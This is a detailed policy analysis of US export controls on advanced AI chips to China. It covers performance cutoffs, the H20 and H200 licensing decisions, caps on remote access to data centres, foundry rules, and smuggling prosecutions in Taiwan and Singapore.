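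| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia also modified a gaming card to get under a US cutoff. The RTX 4090 was above the TPP limit for chips that are not for data centres, so at the end of 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D in China. This version has about 11 per cent fewer of the units that do AI arithmetic, which brought its TPP down to about 4,700.

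In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told a defence conference that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that still enabled Chinese AI, she would control it "the very next day". But BIS left the H20 uncontrolled for more than a year. Nvidia was following the rules as BIS had written them, and it had good commercial reasons to do so, since China brought in $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

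### April 2025: memory speed and the H20

The H20's fast memory suited it to running trained models, despite its low TPP. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia disclosed this the following week and said the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD also needed a licence for its China chip, the MI308. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and AMD warned that it might lose up to $800 million.

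BIS imposed the requirement by letter to the companies and did not amend 3A090, so the figures never entered the public control list. This is quick, but other manufacturers have to guess where the line is, and an ally has no published text to copy into its own law. Senators later used three cutoffs in the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, that analysts generally took to match the letters:

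- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more;
- input/output bandwidth, the speed of the chip's links to other chips, of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more;
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two together.

The H20's memory runs at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the memory cutoff and also above the combined cutoff. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, below the input/output cutoff, but its memory alone would have been enough to require a licence.

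When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old computer formula, it noted that people had been proposing measures of memory and link speed since 1999. It rejected these measures because they were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. Memory bandwidth is easier to find for today's AI chips because Nvidia and AMD advertise it.

The government soon changed its mind about the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October.

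### January 2026: the H200 and the MI325X

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS put the decision into effect with its January rule, which allows case-by-case review for chips below the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth.

| | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
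|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 99.6% | About 6,000 | 92% |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the H200 and the MI325X as examples in the rule. The H200 is well under both limits, but the MI325X is only 88 below the TPP limit of 21,000, so BIS appears to have chosen that number so that the MI325X would qualify.

The January rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fit just under the cutoff. According to BIS's summary, the milder review covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia had built the H20 to fit under a TPP of 2,400, but it could not expect the milder review for a new chip built for China with a TPP of 20,900. An applicant must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them, and must stay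 within a cap on the volume shipped to China.

The milder standard covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS would still presume denial if a supplier in Taiwan applied to send H200s directly to Shanghai, which would be a re-export, or if a Chinese company wanted the chips for a data centre in another country. So a Chinese cloud company has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. This fits a policy of letting through a known number of chips by a route that the US government can watch, though it seems backwards if the aim is to keep computing power out of China.

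The route also made it possible to charge for the chips. Trump had said that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On 14 January 2026 he instead signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. It applies to chips in two narrow ranges:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200;
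- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which includes the MI325X.

Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff, so it falls mainly on chips that pass through the country on their way abroad. For example, a foundry in Taiwan makes H200s, and the owner brings them into the United States, where customs collects the tariff. After the required laboratory test, the owner exports them to China under the BIS licence. The United States can tax these chips as imports because shipments under the licence must start there.

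### What was licensed and shipped

BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year. The government granted some licences, but sales were slow to follow. In mid-January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not allowed into China. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large technology companies. At the end of February Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had licences for many Chinese customers, had received orders and was restarting production.

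The details come from companies and journalists because BIS publishes little about individual licences. It told a commenter in 2023 that the law generally requires it to withhold such information unless disclosure is in the national interest. Outsiders can therefore see that an American licence was not enough for a sale, but they cannot easily count the chips BIS approved.

The rule also shows that a higher cutoff doesn't necessarily lead to more exports, because Beijing can refuse chips that Washington is willing to sell. Beijing has reasons to limit purchases, including wanting to build up Chinese chipmakers.

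### Should the number stay put?

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known argument for a strict cutoff. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, and that it now needed as large a lead as possible. A fixed cutoff fits this aim well, because it becomes stricter as the market advances, even if BIS does nothing. In 2022 the 4,800 cutoff was 30 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the H100. It is about 8 per cent of the B300's.

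Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed writing a version of this into law. Their SAFE Chips Act, introduced in December 2025, would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from loosening the limits on chips for China. That month Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, supported the same position with an estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap would grow to about 17 times by 2027. He relied partly on Huawei's published plans, in which the chip due in early 2026 had less computing power than the one Huawei was already selling. If he is right, China cannot soon replace the chips the United States withholds, which removes one of the main reasons to raise a cutoff.

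A fixed cutoff eventually catches ordinary products, as the old computer controls did, and gaming cards have already reached the 4,800 cutoff. A commenter on the 2022 rule also warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it acted alone, alienated its allies and stopped its companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. BIS replied that it would regularly review the controls, including numerical parameters that might need to change over time.

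Others want the cutoff to rise with the market, so that China can buy chips somewhat behind the best. Trump defended the H200 decision by noting that American customers were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and would soon have its Rubin chips, neither of which he was offering to China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that sales of older American chips would take business from Huawei. Huang, whose company stands to gain from such sales, said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years and called the controls a failure.

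The fall in market share does not by itself show that the controls helped China catch up in computing power. Chinese companies could buy more domestic chips and still have less computing power than they would have had with Nvidia's. The argument that Nvidia's sales would weaken Huawei also assumes that Huawei lacks customers. If Huawei is instead limited by how many advanced chips Chinese foundries can make, it will sell everything it can produce whether or not Nvidia is in the market. McGuire's estimates support the view that production is the limit.

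The January 2026 limits do not rise automatically with the market either. They apply to chips that were already on sale, so BIS would have to issue another rule to admit a newer generation. Supporters of a lag would also have to say how they measure it, because the same gap can look modest in years and large in computing power. The H200 went on sale in 2024 and was roughly two years old when BIS changed its policy, but the B300 has nearly four times its TPP.

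A third group would tie the cutoff to what Chinese firms can make. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should stay one step ahead of what China can build, so that Chinese developers keep buying American chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter version, a "rolling technical threshold", that August. It would limit exports to chips at most slightly better than those China could produce at scale, and would hold China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's.

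This approach has the clearest precedent, since BIS took Chinese clusters into account when it set the APP cutoff in 2006, but it is the hardest to turn into a number. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000. An official who looked only at that chip might set the cutoff somewhat above 12,000, well above 4,800 but still too low to allow H200 exports. An official who looked at how many 910Cs Huawei could make might choose a much lower figure, since a chip made in small quantities does little to replace imports. Moolenaar's phrase "at scale" is meant to deal with this, but officials would have to estimate Chinese production, which Chinese companies have reasons to hide or exaggerate.

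Lutnick's approach might slow Huawei down if Chinese developers would rely on American chips when they could buy them. But Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, even though the United States was willing to sell it, and hesitated over the H200 in 2026. This suggests that Beijing will support its own chipmakers at almost any American cutoff. That weakens the case for raising the cutoff to keep Chinese customers, though it doesn't settle whether the cutoff should stay at 4,800.

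## When is computing power counted across many chips?

The cutoff in entry 3A090, whatever level BIS sets, does not limit how many chips a buyer combines. A large cluster of weak chips can match a smaller cluster of strong ones, at least in peak arithmetic. About 5,070 of Nvidia's H20s, which fall outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b, have the same combined total processing performance (TPP) as 758 H100s.

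A cutoff for single chips also does not prevent renting, since a Chinese company can use an H100 in a Malaysian data centre without importing it. After BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). It links their rise mainly to data centres serving Chinese customers, but suspects that some of the chips were also sent on to China.

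BIS was already counting computing power across chips in October 2022, when it began requiring licences for certain items going into Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer by the combined 64-bit or 32-bit computing power that fits in 41,600 cubic feet. That definition suits a machine in one hall in China but not AI work on shorter numbers in a rented data centre abroad, and BIS's later rules add up TPP instead.

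### Allowances for countries and companies

BIS first tried to ration AI chips worldwide by aggregate TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. A US-led group had almost unrestricted access to the chips, and arms-embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could each import up to a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

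A company could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. In a middle-group country, an operator that passed a security review could eventually obtain more than six times the country's allowance. Everyone else there had to share the national cap, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned clients of a race among importers to use it up.

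In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it formally withdrew in November 2026. The national caps depended on where the chips were, so BIS would have counted a Polish data centre's chips against Poland's cap whether its customers were Polish or Chinese.

### The 50 per cent cap on sales to China

In its January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review to the H200 and similar chips, BIS set a proportional limit instead of a fixed allowance. Applicants must certify that shipments of a product to China and Macau will be no more than 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, so the percentage is the same whether it is calculated from the number of chips or from their aggregate TPP.

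Suppose a company has shipped 300,000 units of a chip with a TPP of 15,000 to American customers, or 4.5 billion TPP in all. It can send China and Macau up to 150,000 units, or 2.25 billion TPP. If it has already sent 120,000, it can send 30,000 more. Selling another 40,000 in the United States would raise the limit by 20,000, but sales in Germany would not raise it.

The cap applies to each product separately and depends on how many of the same chip American companies buy. If they had bought a million, the limit for China would be 500,000. Once American data centres switch to a newer model, the seller cannot count sales of that model towards the limit on the old one. The cap keeps China's share of any one product below America's, but it does not limit the total computing power China can buy.

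BIS also required the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers and "prevent unauthorized remote access" by parties that the EAR restricts. That condition covers licensed chips inside China. BIS addressed rented chips located outside China ten months later.

### The 12 million cutoff

The data-centre control in section 744.24 of the EAR took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies when an exporter knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. No licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

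Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96. A data centre can give these companies access to 757 H100s and stay under the cutoff, but 758 would exceed it by 656 TPP. Operators usually buy servers with eight H100s each, so the limit is 94 servers.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
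| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, slower version | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia B300, faster version | About 60,000 | 201 |

The MI325X figure comes from the National Law Review and is 7 higher than a peak rate of 2,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second would give. For the B300, the National Law Review's rough conversion uses 54,000 per chip, which gives 223 chips. Differences between versions of the B300 did not affect its classification under 3A090, but they can affect whether a group of chips exceeds this cutoff. Nvidia sells the chip in racks of 72, and three racks total about 11.7 million at 54,000 per chip, just under the cutoff, but about 13 million at 60,000, which is over it.

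Only chips that the control covers count towards the total. Aggregate TPP is the sum for the specified chips and products, mainly those in 3A090.a, 3A090.b, 4A090 and the .z entries, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A data centre renting out 5,070 H20s would therefore appear to provide no regulated computing power. Because the single-chip cutoff still determines which chips count, BIS has solved the problem of rented chips but not that of large clusters of weaker ones.

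BIS wants to keep restricted companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough check on whether a cutoff of 12 million TPP is the right size for that. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so renting a cluster like that abroad would now need a licence. But TPP is a rate, and the cutoff does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. Renting 800 similar chips for a weekend would exceed it. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the training run, or a little under two months. A customer could do the same work below the cutoff with 757 similar chips in about five months, assuming no loss of efficiency.

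Both the National Law Review and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) note that 12 million is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million. The comparison makes the new cutoff look stricter than it is for most operators. The older number limited what a customer could receive in a year, whoever used the chips. Under the new cutoff, a data centre with 100,000 H100s and no customers from the restricted countries has no computing power that counts toward the limit.

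### Adding up sites and customers

Without further rules, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of two buildings and rent them all to the same Chinese company. BIS therefore counts access across "linked data centers", which it defines as facilities that use networks to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the buildings do not have to be close together or have a dedicated cable between them.

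Large cloud companies connect their sites in roughly this way so that work can move when one site is busy or fails. For them, the relevant total may be the computing power that Chinese customers use across a region or even the world. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest, but it is less clear how much separation they would need. Two sites that only keep copies of each other's data probably do not act as a unified whole, but many networks fall between that and a single shared pool.

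It is also uncertain whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to separate customers. If it rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each gets about 6.3 million TPP and the two together get 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve this case. BIS's introduction to the rule supports both readings, referring in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". A cautious operator would add the two amounts, because the control is meant to limit what restricted companies get in total.

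The National Law Review concludes that the new control does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States, because the chips there have not left the country. An American company running a data centre in Japan is not exempt. WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception in this control for operators with US headquarters.

### Knowing the customer's customers

Under the EAR, an exporter's "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a server maker cannot avoid having such knowledge by not asking questions. BIS expects the server maker to get information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a restricted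 use unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

The checks also have to go beyond the companies that pay the data centre. According to BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the control includes renting to a company from an unrestricted country if that company trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. For example, a French software firm might rent 800 H100s in Norway to train a model under contract for a company in Shenzhen. The data centre has no Chinese customer, but the server maker may still need a licence if it has reason to know about the contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms, because many customers have no duty to tell a data centre how they use its chips or for whom.

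Even when an export needs no licence, suppliers must notify recipients that they will need one if they later use the hardware to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The EAR normally exempts some foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow companies to rely on that exemption when they have reason to know of the restricted use.

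### Existing customers and recommender systems

BIS gave data centres already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies a 90-day period that ends on 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators who want to continue must have a licence by then, and that a pending application is not enough.

BIS does not define "significant" in this provision, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million cutoff. WilmerHale finds that BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would lift. The stated consequence of operating without one is that the operator may "face future export restrictions". An operator that misses the date therefore cannot easily tell whether it is breaking the law or only risking its future supply of chips.

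BIS exempts data centres that provide the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, provided the exporter files a report. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video in an app. BIS's reason is that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for these tasks, and WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes systems that generate new content. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Singapore to rank its products under the exemption, but would lose it if it used some of them to write the product descriptions.

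The exemption probably leaves much ordinary commerce unrestricted. It is also hard to police, because the same chips can run both kinds of program and a data centre's operator often cannot tell which kind a customer is running.

### Did the controls always cover renting?

For years, BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the service provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

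In October 2023 BIS added a licence requirement for AI chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Companies generally took this to cover a Chinese firm's own subsidiary in Singapore, for example, but not a Singaporean data centre with Chinese customers.

BIS now says the requirement was always broader. In its introduction to the November rule, it says that "for an entity" includes shipments on behalf of a restricted company, such as when that company bought the chips indirectly or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The two controls can therefore give different results for the same data centre.

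| Invented data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 H100s | 120, all to one company | No (1.9 million) | Yes (60 per cent) |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000, all to one company | Yes (31.7 million) | No (20 per cent) |

The small data centre is well below the new cutoff, but on BIS's reading its supplier may have needed a licence as early as 2023. The large one needs a licence only under the new control.

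BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the control is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment restrictions. The legal argument for it is reasonable. The 2009 opinion was about the company providing a service, while section 744.24 is about the hardware, which stays subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. If an operator starts using its chips for restricted customers, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. On this view, BIS can regulate the chips without regulating the rental.

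The argument is weaker for past deployments than for future ones. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect applying a new prohibition retroactively. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Jones Day both say that restricted companies could rent abroad before the rule.

BIS's guidance from May 2025 also does not fit easily with its new reading. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. If such a supply already needed a licence whenever the Chinese companies were the main users, BIS would probably have said so. BIS could answer that the warning covered cases below 50 per cent, but a company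 reading it in 2025 had little reason to infer that a stricter rule applied above that level.

WilmerHale separately questions BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorises most of these controls. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it express power over access through cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. The inference is plausible, though agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. The objection is strongest when an operator changes customers without moving any hardware, because the only change is a new rental contract.

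BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It has since issued instructions for the reports that exporters must file to claim an exclusion from some licence requirements, but these do not deal with the dispute over past rentals. The rule would be difficult to challenge directly in court, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review of agency rules. A company is more likely to contest the 50 per cent test if BIS tries to penalise it for an old shipment, which BIS can generally do within five years of a violation. Until then, companies that supplied such data centres have to decide whether to report themselves for sales they believed were legal.

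## Why does Washington want allies to have their own rules?

A Taiwanese foundry that sends an H100 to Shanghai without permission already breaks US law, even if no American takes part in the sale. But US law gives American officials no power to search a warehouse in Taiwan, seize a server there or arrest the seller. Washington needs Taiwan's police, prosecutors and customs officers to do that. They act under Taiwan's law, so Washington wants the cutoffs in that law too.

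### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is really a family of rules. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced new ones for chipmaking equipment, and by January 2025 the family took up ten paragraphs of the EAR. Some target a country, such as Russia, and others target companies on the Entity List. Under the version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it meets two tests:

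- The chip is of a controlled kind, which usually means that it falls under entry 3A090.
- The chip comes from American know-how. Either it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or the factory that made it (or a "major component" of that factory) is.

A single machine can be a major component if the factory could not make the chip without it. TSMC uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers design their chips with American software. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it extremely hard to make a chip above the cutoffs without US technology, software or tools, so the FDPR covers practically every AI chip that an ally's foundry could produce.

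In 2022 the rule for AI chips applied to exports to China. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026. BIS therefore has jurisdiction wherever the chip goes, although whether a licence is needed still depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

The de minimis rule usually exempts foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of their value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. This does little for sellers of AI hardware, because the FDPR has no minimum share. According to the National Law Review, a foreign-made 3A090 chip stays subject to the EAR after another foreign company builds it into a board or server. One such chip is therefore enough to make the EAR apply to a $10 million machine.

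The exemption can still help a company that puts American-made chips, such as those from TSMC's plant in Arizona, into a much larger foreign system, as long as the company does not know of a restricted data-centre use.

### What a foundry can know about a chip

Jurisdiction is of little use if the foundry cannot tell which chips are above the cutoff. The designer knows, but the foundry may not, because its contract can forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and working out a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a sign that a product probably needed a licence. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the tests in 3A090, and that some customers would misstate what their chips could do.

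BIS therefore tied the presumption in its January 2025 foundry rule to the manufacturing process. The presumption covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry knows its own process, so it can tell whether the presumption applies without having to trust the customer.

If the designer is approved or authorized, the foundry can accept the designer's own figures for TPP and performance density. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese firms, MediaTek and Realtek.

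A foundry can also overcome the presumption if the company that packages the chip certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company must be either the foundry itself, working outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an OSAT that BIS has approved. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's introduction to the rule gives no figure for 2028. About a third of the 24 OSATs on the first approved list are Taiwanese.

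Nobody has to count anything. The packager multiplies the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre by the area of the die, and then adds up the dies in the package. Suppose the process fits 100 million per square millimetre:

1. A die of 250 square millimetres has an approximate count of 25 billion, which is below the limit.
2. A package with two of these dies has 50 billion, which is above it.

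BIS counts the transistors in the finished package because a foundry that sends its dies elsewhere for packaging cannot be sure what they will become. The 30-billion-transistor limit also separates most phone processors from data-centre chips. Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. But a large laptop processor can exceed the limit with a modest TPP, so the designer's own figures matter a great deal to the industry.

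### Why Taiwanese designers can be authorized

To count as authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter.

BIS says the places on this list belong to multilateral export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, "have the authority to control key items of concern", or otherwise have an incentive to ensure compliance. Taiwan is not in Wassenaar, so it must qualify through its legal powers or its incentives. BIS is thus already relying on Taiwan's own export law, although that law does not yet cover the chips in question. When a committee of US agencies decides whether to approve a designer, it also considers the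 export controls of the country where the designer is headquartered.

A designer keeps its authorized status after 31 December 2026 only if it has applied for approval, and then for no more than 180 days from the application. A small Taiwanese firm that applied on 15 December 2026 would have until 13 June 2027 to get approval, unless BIS moves the date again. Designers that don't get approval can still sell small chips without a licence on the basis of a transistor count, but will need licences for larger ones.

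In its November 2026 rule, BIS closed the transistor-count route to designers from riskier places. A designer is disqualified if it is located in such a place or if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Previously, a Chinese designer's chip with 20 billion transistors could overcome the presumption if the packager vouched for the count. Since 19 November, the presumption has applied unless the designer itself is approved or authorized.

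| Designer | Fewer transistors than the limit | More transistors than the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Designer's own TPP figure counts | Designer's own TPP figure counts |
| Authorized, for example a Taiwanese firm that supplies the required information | Designer's own TPP figure counts | Designer's own TPP figure counts |
| Neither, from a US partner country or Taiwan | Packager's count is enough | Licence needed for every destination |
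| Neither, from group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly restricted countries | Licence needed for every destination | Licence needed for every destination |

### Eighteen months of doubt

The foundry rule required foundries to presume that a chip was 3A090.a, but the worldwide licence requirement for such chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Once BIS decided not to enforce that rule, it was unclear what the presumption still required. If TSMC sent advanced dies to an unknown designer in Singapore, for instance, the dies might count as 3A090.a but need no licence, because Singapore was not then a restricted destination.

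Members of both parties in Congress have questioned whether the foundry rule still applies. Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the end of the AI Diffusion Rule but asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in force. McGuire raised the same issue after BIS issued guidance on AI chip exports on 31 May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In July Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, that the agency had recreated the conditions that once let Huawei obtain TSMC's chips. Kessler had testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US law, but Warren complained that he had not confirmed the worldwide licence requirement, which was meant to catch front companies that a foundry had failed to recognise.

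BIS settled the question in November 2026 by writing a worldwide licence requirement for unapproved designers into a separate section of the EAR. For 18 months before that, a decision in Washington about one rule had weakened a check on foundries in Taiwan. A Taiwanese permit requirement for the same chips would have stayed in force. That is an argument for allied rules, though American officials have less reason to make it.

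### What a US agency cannot do abroad

BIS can fine a foreign company, put it on the Entity List or cut it off from American goods, and the Justice Department can charge a foreign citizen with a crime. But American officials need the host government's consent to inspect a warehouse, carry out a search or make an arrest abroad.

The United States cannot always extradite people accused of breaking its export controls. Most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so an ally with no similar export offence may be unable to hand over a suspect on that charge. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a suspect who stays there can be tried only in Taiwan's courts, for breaking Taiwanese law.

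Three cases show how far each side's powers go.

### TSMC's chips in a Huawei processor

In late 2024 it emerged that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor contained dies made by TSMC, although the United States had restricted Huawei's chip supply since 2020. According to a Reuters report by Alper, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered the dies, and BIS wrote the foundry rule in response. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Warren's letter puts the number of chips at "potentially millions".

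TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might be fined $1 billion or more, as Tweakers' *Reuters* recounts in Dutch. US law limits civil penalties for export violations to twice the transaction's value (or a much smaller fixed sum), so a fine of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million. No settlement appears to have followed.

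The United States had strong power over TSMC, which earns most of its revenue from American customers and cannot run its factories without American machines. But that power did nothing to bring back the chips. Taiwan's list of goods restricted for export to China included no integrated circuits, so its customs officers had no reason based on the contents to hold the shipments.

But a matching rule in Taiwan might not have prevented this. Sophgo was an ordinary customer, and the difficulty was finding out what the chips were and who would end up with them. A Taiwanese permit officer would have depended on the same customer statements as TSMC. The foundry rule addresses that difficulty more directly than a cutoff in Taiwanese law would, because it does not rely on the customer's word.

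### The Keelung servers

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China. One was from Nvidia and two were from the American server maker Super Micro, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number charged at eight.

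Prosecutors say that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China, some through other Asian countries. The other 56 of the 130 servers in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) are still in Taiwan after an attempt to send them failed. If each server held eight B300s, as is normal, the 74 contained 592 chips with an aggregate TPP of at least 32 million. On paper that equals the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, although the B300's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is much less useful for training.

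Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including an Nvidia manager whom they call the "key figure" in releasing the chips. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said the two defendants linked to it were former employees and that its own cooperation with the authorities had led to their arrest.

The prosecutors had no export offence to use, so they appear to have charged forgery and breach of trust. The five-year maximum is consistent with this, since Taiwan's Criminal Code sets that limit for both. The prosecutors must prove that someone falsified a document, or that an employee harmed the employer by betraying its interests. They do not have to prove that the chips were above a cutoff. Sellers who filled in their papers truthfully, with their employer's full knowledge, might have committed no crime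 in Taiwan by sending the same servers to the same buyers.

The clearest practical reason for an ally to have its own rule is that it makes chip smuggling easier to prosecute. Under the export offence that Taiwan's government has now proposed, a prosecutor would need to show that a server was on the control list and went to China without a permit. A B300's total processing performance (TPP) is easy to establish from a datasheet, whereas a breach-of-trust case can depend on what managers knew and which internal rules they broke.

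The case also shows that local authorities can already act without such a law. Taiwanese prosecutors investigated the sellers and charged them fairly quickly, given that the B300 only came on the market in 2025. BIS could have put the companies on the Entity List but could not have brought the nine people before a judge in Keelung.

### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Its prosecutors have brought a large case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, but they brought it entirely under Singapore's laws on fraud and money laundering.

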